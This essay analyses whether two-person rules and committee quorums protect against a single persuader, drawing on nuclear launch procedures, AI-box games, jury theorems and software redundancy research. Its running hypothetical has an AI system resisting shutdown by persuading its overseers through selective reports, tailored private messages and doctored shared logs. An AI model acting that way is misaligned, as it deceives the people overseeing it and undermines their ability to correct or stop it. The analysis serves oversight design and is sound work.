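# Can Multi-Person Authorization Withstand One Persuader Who Reaches Every Decision-Maker?

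## Two-person rules, committees and a persuader who reaches everyone

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present and to consent before an act can go ahead. Banks use it for vaults by giving two employees one part of the combination each. Some companies require two executives to sign a cheque, payment software can hold a transfer until a second user approves it, and airlines in the United States keep two crew members in the cockpit throughout a flight. A committee that must vote before an act goes ahead extends the same idea to more people. In all these cases, the designers assume that if one person goes wrong, another person looking at the same act will notice or refuse.

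That assumption looks weaker when a single party can influence everyone whose consent counts. The party might be a fraudster, a lobbyist, or an AI system that a committee is thinking of shutting down. If it can convince all of them of the same falsehood, extra members may not add much of a check. People disagree about how often this happens and what to do when it does. The rule's best-known use, in nuclear missile crews, helps show what it was for.

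### The Minuteman launch crew

The Minuteman is a land-based nuclear missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since the 1960s. Two officers staff each underground launch control center. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes how the crews worked during the Cold War. At the start of a shift, each officer put a personal padlock on the box that held the launch keys, so neither could open it alone. A launch order would have come by radio as a coded message, and both officers had to agree, using secret authentication codes, that it was genuine. Only then would they open the box, take a key each and turn the keys at the same moment. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* puts the two key switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to work both.

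Even then the crew had cast only one vote. A second had to come from another launch control center or an airborne command post.

Each of these measures guards against a different failure. The padlocks stop an officer from getting at the keys alone, and the distance stops an officer who has both keys from using them. Both officers check the message, so one who misreads it, or pretends to, still has to get the other to agree. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the commander calls out codes during the countdown and the deputy repeats them, which can catch a code that was misread or misspoken. The vote from outside guards against both officers making the same mistake or colluding.

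The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which apply to the Minuteman III, still require two certified officers to be on duty together. Both must authenticate an order before starting to enable or launch a missile. One of them may sleep, but not while the authentication codes are out of their locked container or while anyone from outside the crew is in the room. The restriction on outsiders has a narrow exception for certain senior commanders.

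### What the rule guards against

The two-person rule dates from the late 1950s. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, wrote a memorandum on accidental and unauthorized nuclear detonation. *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) dates it to 15 October 1958 and presents it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. The blog Isegoria, in *Nuclear Explosion*, reprints Iklé's later recollection that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. His study recommended coded locks and two people at all critical controls. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* describes the danger as a single deranged officer or an unauthorized civilian setting off a weapon.

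The U.S. Air Force now calls the rule the two-person concept. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) gives the official definition, which aims to minimize and detect opportunities for "a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or ..." on a weapon, a weapon system or a critical part. The Air Force's 2013 wording claimed slightly more, that a lone individual "cannot perform" such an act. The online archive The President and the Bomb quotes that wording in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*.

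To meet the definition, each of the two people must be certified under a program that screens for reliability, be trained in weapons safety, know the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. Members must also step in to stop a wrong procedure.

At least three different things can lead to a wrong launch, or for that matter a wrong payment or a wrong committee vote:

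- A rogue individual with access knowingly does something that nobody authorized.
- A loyal individual makes an honest mistake.
- An outside party changes what every approver believes, so that all of them, loyal and competent, consent to something they would have refused had they known the facts.

The Air Force wrote its two-person rule to guard against both rogues and mistakes. A rogue might attempt an "unauthorized procedure", and the glossary uses "tamper" only for doing such things knowingly. An "incorrect act" covers honest mistakes. A second person helps in both cases because the fault lies with only one of them. If one officer takes a bribe, has a breakdown or misreads a digit, the other is as reliable as before.

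This reasoning doesn't apply to the outside persuader, who could convince both officers of the same false claim. Both would still hold their certificates, and neither would do anything the other would recognize as wrong. The U.S. Air Force requires a violation report when a lone individual in a protected zone has had the opportunity to tamper, but neither officer is alone here, so this rule would not require a report.

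Launch officers are in something like this position whenever an order arrives. Both act on the same order, and they can confirm that it came from the proper source but not that it is wise or that the warning behind it is real. In the National Park Service's account, that warning would have come from satellites or coastal radars, then gone through the North American Aerospace Defense Command to the President, who alone could authorize a launch. If the sensors had shown an attack that was not happening, and the President had believed the warning, the order would still have been genuine. Both officers and the crew in the second launch center would have authenticated it correctly, and all four people would have turned their keys because of the same false warning.

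Air Force engineers make a similar assumption in the safety design of equipment. They treat targeting data that arrives through national command channels as valid on receipt.

Major Harold Hering pointed to this gap when he asked how he could tell that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. In *NC3 Decision Making* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), the historian Wellerstein (2019) expects most people to agree that an officer in a silo should not make that judgment. He then asks who should, since a two-person rule is standard everywhere in the handling of American nuclear weapons except at the top. He also thinks it is too narrow to worry only about a mad president. A leader might respond terribly to a crisis, or judge badly with bellicose advisers urging him on, and in the latter case the worry is what other people have told him.

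I don't mean this as a criticism of the silo. Civilians make the decisions there and officers carry them out, and a crew that weighed the merits of its orders would create problems of its own. The Air Force doesn't completely trust a pair of officers either. Under a procedure it calls split knowledge, it divides the information in some critical components so that not even a two-person team has all of it. That is a sensible safeguard against two people colluding, but it doesn't protect against a false belief they share with everyone above them.

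### A committee judging an AI system

A committee that has to weigh the merits of a case is more exposed than a launch crew. Take three people at a company who must decide whether an AI system may keep running. The system has done things that nobody asked for, and some of the engineers want to shut it down. It can also write and answer questions, and what it writes argues for its own continuation. (Whatever "wanting" to continue amounts to in such a system, its output pushes that way, and the example needs nothing more.)

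The three members are approvers, meaning people whose consent counts toward authorizing an act. The AI system is the persuader, the single party trying to move the approvers toward the outcome it wants, using true or false claims. The system may be right that it is safe and that the shutdown would be a mistake, in which case a committee that nobody could persuade would decide wrongly. Persuasion becomes a problem when the system's case is false but convincing.

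Matching a code against a card has a right answer, and an officer can do it without help from whoever sent the message. Whether an AI system's odd behavior was a harmless fault or a warning sign is much less clear-cut, and the approvers will probably want to ask the best-informed source, which may well be the system itself.

One persuader can reach all three approvers in several ways:

- It can write one report for everybody. If the report leaves out the single most damaging incident, all three members miss it.
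- It can talk to each of them separately. An engineer hears about test results, a lawyer about contracts with customers, a manager about the cost of an outage. The three accounts need not agree with each other, and nobody will notice unless the members compare notes.
- It can feed facts through tools that they share, such as logs, dashboards, search results or summaries that the system produces or can alter. I find this the most worrying route, since the approver who opens the log thinks of it as checking.
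- It can work through third parties. A colleague, a customer or an outside expert whom the system has already convinced repeats its case in his own words, and the approver hears the claim a second time from what looks like a second source.

The system could use all of these in the same week. The report is a public message, meaning that all approvers receive the same thing, while the separate conversations are private messages, which may differ from one approver to the next. With a public message, the persuader needs one text that works on all three readers, who can then discuss it line by line. Private messages let it fit the argument to each listener, but the listeners may later discover the differences. A shared dashboard would normally be public, though a persuader that controlled it could show each member a different screen.

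### Quorums, defaults and errors

The committee also needs a rule for turning individual votes into a decision. A quorum, often written "k-of-n", is the number k of the n approvers who must agree before the act goes ahead. The Minuteman crew is two-of-two. Some cloud computing services let customers choose both numbers for sensitive operations. For example, a customer could require three of five named people to approve before anyone can open a backup vault. As Wellerstein understands it, a Russian nuclear strike requires authorization from at least two of the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff, who each carry a satchel for this purpose. Whether the president has to be one of the two is unknown.

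The default outcome is what happens if the quorum is not reached. If one officer in a crew of two refuses, that crew does not launch. For the committee, the default depends on how the question is worded. If the system needs two votes to keep running, a committee that cannot agree shuts it down. If the engineers need two votes to shut it down, the same deadlock leaves it running, and the persuader has fewer people to win over.

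Technical settings can also contain hidden defaults. According to the National Park Service's account of the Cold War, a launch required a second vote. Current U.S. Air Force missile rules mention a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, which gives other launch centers time to recognize a single launch command and inhibit it. Normally at least two centers in a squadron must be able to do so for every missile. The timer seems to make sense only if a lone command could eventually take effect when nobody objects. If so, a second crew's silence would allow a launch that a strict two-vote requirement would block.

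How much protection a quorum gives depends on whether its members' errors are independent or correlated. Errors are independent when one approver's mistake doesn't change the likelihood that another makes it too. If one member has a fever and skips a page, the others are no more likely to skip it. Errors are correlated when approvers tend to be wrong on the same occasions, which can happen even if they don't know each other. For example, three strangers who read the same doctored log will tend to reach the same wrong conclusion. The log is then a common cause, a single factor that produces errors in several approvers at once. The stronger the correlation, the less protection each additional approver adds.

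Independence in this sense is easy to confuse with the kind described in a company's rules. Three members from different departments, with different bosses and no interest in the outcome, can still make strongly correlated errors if they all got their facts from the same source. Three old friends who each inspected different raw records might do better.

As Wellerstein understood China's system in 2019, the heads of two civilian committees had to act together to initiate a nuclear strike, but one person headed both. He concludes that a system which uses several roles as a check should not let one person hold them all. Israel may have a better arrangement. It reportedly requires the assent of the prime minister and the defense minister, and brings in another minister when one person holds both posts. A list of office-holders is enough to reveal the overlap in the Chinese case. But if three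 approvers have all taken their facts from one persuader, the list will show three names, and an auditor would have to ask each of them where the facts came from.

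## The view that more approvers make persuasion harder

People who trust extra approvers start from the point that a persuader that has supplied the facts to all three approvers still needs a yes from each. Many of these people came to the question through a game with a single gatekeeper.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI sealed in hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers. He thought an AI much smarter than people would talk its way out. To test this, he played the AI in a private chat with someone who was sure he would never let it out. This person, the gatekeeper, had sole power to release the AI. They talked for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still refused, Yudkowsky paid him.

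Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let him out. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, having won three of five games in total.

He wrote the full rules only after the second game. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and the release has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist however he likes, including by refusing without giving a reason. If he tests something the AI has given him, the AI player decides the result. Neither player may reveal what they said.

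The rules also allow only one gatekeeper. He may ask the AI to answer objections from imaginary friends, but he can't make it face a simulated committee, and he can't talk to real friends himself. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, which discusses another game, wrote that he would probably respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and running its argument past some other smart people, something the game doesn't allow.

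Yudkowsky used a single gatekeeper because his opponents claimed that nothing could change their own minds, and a committee would have tested a different claim. He did list committee versions as ideas for later, but he had no time to run them and left them to others. In one of them, each gatekeeper can physically release the AI but has the right to do so only together with the others. The AI may talk secretly with any of them, and any of them may report the conversation, truthfully or falsely.

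So the games are fairly weak evidence, and only about one person at a time. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". He played his first games against people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, and outsiders cannot check the arguments that moved them. Later players got mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes beating a gatekeeper under stricter rules that barred the gatekeeper from multitasking or typing one-letter replies to everything. He still thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were the exception. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes giving in.

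### Half an inch on a five-inch fence

After Tuxedage lost an earlier game as the AI, one writer in the forum discussion complained about the setting. He argued that anybody who believes an AI is dangerous and persuasive should at least require several people to be present whenever someone talks to it, and should release it only if a significant number of them agree. A group of mutually suspicious people, he said, is much harder to convince than one person. He did not blame Yudkowsky, since people really had proposed the weak arrangement that the game tests.

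Another writer replied that adding approvers was like adding half an inch to a five-inch fence. To a capable enough agent, the writer argued, a person is a causal system made of brain areas, and a group is another causal system made of several interacting copies of the same parts.

The first writer thought that half an inch was wrong by orders of magnitude, but he conceded a good deal. An AI of the kind his critic had in mind would be dangerously likely to escape even a competent arrangement, and acting on its advice would be extremely dangerous even if it stayed inside. When someone asked him for evidence, he appealed to real-world security practice rather than to any experiment. (A third contributor drew up a list of ways in which a group might be the easier target.)

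Much of this disagreement is about how often the persuader fails with one person, and some arithmetic makes that visible.

### Winning over everyone

Suppose the AI system's case for its own continuation is false, and it may keep running only if all three members of the committee agree. If it has an independent 30% chance of convincing each member, its chance of convincing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. With n approvers and a chance p for each, the chance of convincing all of them is pⁿ. To have a 30% chance of convincing all three, the system would need a 67% chance of convincing each one.

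| Chance of convincing each approver | One approver | Three, all must agree | Five, all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 97.0% | 95.1% |

The table has a case that supports each forum writer. Against a persuader that succeeds 30% of the time, two extra approvers cut the risk from 30% to 2.7%. Against one that succeeds 99% of the time, two extra approvers do almost nothing, and it would take 360 approvers to bring the risk down to 2.7%. Yudkowsky won three games out of five, or 60%. Five games against hand-picked opponents can't support an estimate, but a committee of three would stop a persuader of about that strength most of the time.

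A weaker version of the argument doesn't assume that the approvers judge independently. If an act already requires the engineer's consent, also requiring the lawyer's can't make it more likely to go ahead, provided the engineer votes as she would have alone. At worst, the lawyer always agrees with her and adds no protection. Critics of larger committees dispute that condition, because people may judge differently when they know others are judging too.

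The same multiplication lowers the chances of a persuader that is telling the truth. If the system is safe and each member would accept an honest case 80% of the time, all three accept it only 51% of the time. A company can tolerate this if it can restart a system that it shut down by mistake, and if leaving a dangerous one running might do irreversible harm. The arithmetic also assumes that a deadlock means shutdown. If a shutdown needed all three votes, a persuader could keep the system running by winning over one member.

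### One report is enough

Each approver may also notice what the persuader is doing and tell the others, and the defenders need only one such report. If each approver has an independent 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). With three approvers it is 49%, and with ten it is 89%. Under a unanimity rule, the persuader must also win over every approver.

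This protection is easy to count twice. An approver who reports the system for lying was presumably not going to vote for it, so she is already among the 70% it fails to convince. If the system got one attempt at each member and the committee then voted, her report would change nothing, because her refusal would already have blocked approval.

Reports matter because a persuader can try again. If the system can approach members as often as it likes, with a new 30% chance of success each time, every member eventually consents, and requiring unanimity only delays the outcome. Suppose each try also carries a 20% chance that the member reports it, and any report ends the whole attempt. The system then has a 60% chance of persuading any one member before that member reports it, and a 21.6% chance of persuading all three. That is still much higher than the 2.7% chance it would have with only one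 try per member, which suggests that a committee should limit the number of approaches as well as encourage reports.

A company that wanted its approvers to step in, as the Air Force's must, would also have to decide in advance who handles a report and whether the vote stops while they look into it. Yudkowsky suggests that a gatekeeper might report falsely. An approver whom the system has already won over could use a report to discredit the one who still refuses.

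### Enforcing the count

The forum writer's third point was that an organization can enforce the number of approvers with locks, guards or cryptography. Even if a persuader can convince people, a lock that requires several keys won't open with one.

The cryptographic version rests on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose that a secret number unlocks the system and that any two of three approvers should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number, and gives each approver a different point on the rest of the line. Two points determine a line, so any two approvers together can find the secret. One approver alone learns nothing about it, because a line can be drawn through that approver's point from any possible secret on the axis. To require three approvers, the designer uses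 a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

An attacker who holds too few points can't work out the secret with any amount of computing power, because those points don't contain the missing information. Against a very capable adversary, this is a real advantage over ordinary rules, which depend on somebody obeying them. But the machine that combines the points does learn the secret, so it needs guarding too. And the mathematics guarantees only that enough people handed over their points, which they may have done because they believed a lie.

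The writer therefore wanted careful vetting before anyone joined, and he said that relieving anyone who showed signs of being persuaded was a vital part of the policy. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, had already proposed something similar on another forum. Several gatekeepers would have to agree unanimously, and they would talk to the AI as a group or not at all. Arepo wanted gatekeepers with fervent and opposed beliefs, so that no appeal to one conviction would work on all of them. They would include a Kantian, a firm religious believer, a confirmed atheist, an AI pessimist and an AI optimist. The believer would lose her place if anyone suspected her of wavering.

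Replacing people who waver makes sense when they are guarding a boxed AI, because everyone has agreed beforehand that it must stay in. It suits a committee judging an AI system less well, because an engineer who studies the evidence and correctly concludes that the system is safe will also show signs of having been persuaded. If the company replaces everyone who leans that way, it has decided on the shutdown before the vote. It would do better to check how members reached their views, for instance whether they can support them with records that the system didn't write.

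Other proposals keep the persuader at a distance from the people who vote. In *The AI Box Box*, one person talks to the AI but cannot release anything. That person then makes a brief statement to a committee, which must agree unanimously to release it. The AI would have to persuade the committee through someone else's summary, without being able to observe its members. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022) also lists collective decisions and time delays among its promising safeguards, but it counts every additional person who reads a very capable AI's output as another point of failure. The two positions are compatible if a company adds approvers who do not talk to the system.

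### Rules that rely on several approvers

Organizations already require multiple approvers widely, mostly to guard against threats other than persuasion. NIST, the US standards agency, includes the practice in its catalogue of security controls. According to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, an organization chooses which privileged commands need approval from two authorized people, to reduce the risk from insiders. It should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and should weigh the danger of delay where public safety needs an immediate response. A related control, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, covers changes to systems. Both people must be able to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved, which is closer to checking a launch code than to deciding whether the change was a good idea.

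The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* argues that malicious collusion between two or more people is "much less likely" than one person misbehaving alone. That seems right, but a persuader doesn't need its targets to collude or to be malicious.

AI companies use the rule to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. When it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among its security controls. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends reducing the number of people with access, which leaves an attacker fewer targets. *AI Persuasion as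 a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) addresses persuasion directly and suggests multi-person authorization that nobody can bypass for steps such as transferring weights or modifying the sandboxes that contain AI systems.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law,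 which took effect that month, postponed the requirement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

### Independence

The 2.7% and the 67% both come from repeatedly multiplying the same figure, which is correct only if the approvers respond independently. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) touches on this assumption. In general, the chance that all three give in is the chance that the first does, times the chance that the second does once the first has, times the chance that the third does once both have. The second and third of these are usually higher than 30%, because a message that fooled one careful reader is probably persuasive, so the approvers' errors are correlated.

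The 67% figure for five people also depends on each having an independent chance of seeing through the claim. One might remember the incident that the report left out, and another might have read the raw records or know the customer whom the system misquoted. If the only evidence against the claim is in a file that none of them has opened, five approvers will notice no more than one would. A persuader that knows roughly what each member can check can also look for a false claim that none of them can test.

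## The view that one persuader is a shared cause of error

Critics of extra approvers accept that multiplying 30% by itself gives a small number, but they doubt that three people who got their facts from one source should count as three independent approvers. Mathematicians studying juries and engineers studying machines whose backup parts failed together had the same doubt before AI existed.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

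In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a group that votes does better than a single person. He considered questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, which the group settles by majority vote. His theorem needs two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- Independence: the voters' errors are independent.

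If both conditions hold, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

If each of the three members is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, since any of the three may be the one who is wrong). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five members and 92.2% with eleven. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted toward the truth, and with more tosses, it becomes less likely that most come out wrong.

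A persuader can make a committee less reliable than one member deciding alone. If the AI system's case lowers each member's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. Larger groups do worse, at 31.7% for five members and 24.7% for eleven. This happens even when the members judge independently, because the system only has to lower each member's chance of being right below one half.

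That result depends on majority voting. If the system needs everyone's consent to keep running, adding members still lowers the risk, even when each has a 60% chance of being misled. A loss of independence is a harder problem because it weakens both majority voting and unanimous consent.

### Why a larger group does not approach certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Independent Opinions*, explain that people who form their opinions in complete isolation can still err together. For example, strangers who all read the same doctored log can make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives other shared causes of error, such as a witness whom all the jurors heard, concepts and methods they all learned, or noise and heat in the room. A secret ballot keeps jurors from copying each other, but it doesn't remove the influence of a witness they all heard.

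Suppose the committee judges the AI system from a log that the system can alter. The log is sound 80% of the time, and each member then has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The other 20% of the time, the system has doctored the log, and each member's chance is 30%. The members read the log separately and don't influence each other.

One member alone is right 62% of the time, a majority of three 67%, a majority of five 70% and a majority of eleven 75%. Accuracy keeps rising as the committee grows, but it can never pass 80%, which is how often the log is sound. A committee of ten thousand would get practically every case right when the log was sound and practically every case wrong when it was doctored.

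Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general version of this. In their theorem, a larger group still does better, provided that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. But as the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared facts point toward the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way. That limit would be certainty only if each member were more likely to be right than wrong whatever the evidence looked like, even when somebody had forged it. Dietrich (2008) had already argued that Condorcet's two conditions are never justified together. Votes become independent only once you hold fixed everything the voters have in common, and some of that will be misleading.

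In these theorems the misleading cases arise by chance, like occasional sensor failures. A persuader chooses when to mislead, and it has no reason to doctor the log when the truth already supports its case. The 20% in the example is an average over all occasions, but when the system is unsafe, the share of doctored logs could be close to 100%. If it were 100%, a majority of three would be right on 21.6% of those occasions and a majority of eleven on only 7.8%. A committee could therefore have a good overall record and still fail in most of the cases it was set up to catch.

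Correlation between votes doesn't always make a majority less accurate. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Krishna Ladha worked out in 1992 how competent voters must be on average, and how weakly dependent their votes must be, for a majority to beat the average voter. Ladha also showed that a majority can gain accuracy when groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions, even if some of them are poorly informed. Arepo's panel of gatekeepers with opposed convictions relies on a similar effect. For the more usual case, in which voters err in the same direction, Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it.

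### A model of approvers who err together

The log in the last example was either sound or doctored. A model with an adjustable ρ helps show how much harm different degrees of correlation do, and statisticians often use one called the beta-binomial.

Suppose the persuader's case has a strength q, the chance that it convinces any given approver. On each occasion q is the same for every approver, but it varies between occasions because the persuader sometimes has a good story and sometimes a poor one. Given q, the approvers decide independently, so the probability that all n are convinced is qⁿ.

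Suppose q averages 30%. If it is 30% every time, the errors are independent and three approvers all give way 2.7% of the time. If q is instead 10% half the time and 50% the other half, all three give way 6.3% of the time, and nearly all of those failures happen when the case is strong.

The beta-binomial lets q take any value between 0 and 1, and describes how it varies with a beta distribution, a family of curves that two positive numbers, a and b, control. The average of q is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two approvers' decisions is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that three approvers all give way is:

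a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2)

Each further approver adds a factor whose numerator and denominator are both 1 larger than those of the previous factor. An average of 30% and ρ = 0.1 give a + b = 9 and a = 2.7. The three factors are then 2.7/9, 3.7/10 and 4.7/11, or 30%, 37% and about 43%, and their product is 4.7%.

The model assumes that the first approver has a 30% chance of giving way. If she does, the second approver's chance rises to 37%, and if he also gives way, the third approver's chance is about 43%. At ρ = 0.5 these chances are 30%, 65% and 77%. The chances rise even if no approver knows how the others voted, because an approver's giving way suggests that the persuader's case is strong.

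The table gives the chance that every approver gives way when each has a 30% chance on average.

| Approvers | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1, with an argument that works on everyone 4.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.09% | 6.6% | 4.1% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, four approvers all give way 2.3% of the time, which is less often than three independent approvers do (2.7%). At ρ = 0.5, it would take about 36 approvers to get down to 2.7%.

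The last column assumes a different kind of persuader. With probability c, the system has an argument that works on everyone. Otherwise, it persuades each approver independently with probability r. The probability that it persuades all n approvers is then c + (1 − c)rⁿ. Adding approvers shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first, so the risk never falls below c. The column uses c = 4.1% and r = 27%, which give the same 30% average and the same ρ of 0.1 as the third column.

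The two columns with ρ = 0.1 agree exactly for two approvers but differ by a factor of about 45 for ten. A company that had measured how often each approver gives way, and how often each pair gives way together, could not tell from those measurements which column it was in. Similarly, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* explains that majority votes in groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ greatly in accuracy.

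A persuader doesn't need a brilliant argument to convince every member. A forged screen that they all trust could be enough, as in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, where several people approved the same disguised transfer.

### The same effect among AI judges

Some companies might fill out a committee with AI reviewers, which cost much less than people. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly such reviewers' errors are correlated. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Every item had a known correct answer, and the models cast 174,384 votes in all.

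When Li and Hai asked one model the same question several times, its answers were almost perfectly correlated (median 1.00), and taking the majority of three answers was barely better than using one. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Their ρ measures the correlation between underlying scores, which is higher than the correlation between the yes-or-no votes, so it can't be used directly in the table above.

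In their mathematical model, as in the beta-binomial, unanimous approval of a bad proposal is always more likely than it would be if members decided independently. Under majority voting, some error also remains no matter how many members are added. If each judge is right 80% of the time, and correlations are in the range that Li and Hai measured between model families, even an infinitely large committee would still have between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error.

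Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. A persuader that works hardest when its case is false would produce that pattern. But the judges in their study were all models, and nobody was trying to persuade them.

Correlation between advisers can make it far more likely that they are all wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between their underlying scores, all 14 are wrong on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on about one in 70.

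### Programs that failed together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment is described below, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers therefore look for common failure modes and try to remove them, rather than relying on the number of copies alone.

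In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a similar redundancy for software, called N-version programming. Several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions at once and uses the answer most of them give. The reliability calculations assumed that the versions fail independently, so their failure probabilities could be multiplied, as with approvers.

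Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. To qualify, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

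Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, where independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

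About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and Knight and Leveson didn't think their specification had caused them. One explanation they considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Nobody was trying to mislead these programmers, which suggests that a committee's errors could be correlated even without a persuader.

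The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual process with classroom programmers. They said their own, more rigorous experiments had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted similar faults in the code, but that programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input, which is what matters to a voting system. They could find no sign that the critics had ever tested for independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on, did test for independence and also found that the failures were dependent.

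The reply also contains the best evidence that redundancy still helped. A single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three failed on about 40. The published failure counts imply that a majority of three independent programs would have failed on only about one. Correlation therefore made the voting system fail about 35 times as often as it would have with independent programs, but a single program still failed about 17 times as often as the voting system. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method's reliability might fall short of what the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review of the later research, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using different versions brings some gain but no agreement on how large it is.

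In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software, using the original specification and varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Forty-eight of their 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

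These experiments probably overstate how well redundancy defends against a persuader, because the inputs were random. An opponent who knew the 1986 programs would have chosen an input on which several of them failed together, just as a persuader can look for a claim that none of the approvers can test.

It would also be hard for a company to show that no single argument could persuade all its decision-makers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently when the software must be extremely reliable. A committee faces a milder version of this problem. If an argument that works on everyone came up on one occasion in a hundred, a few dozen trial runs would probably miss it.

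### What extra approvers still add

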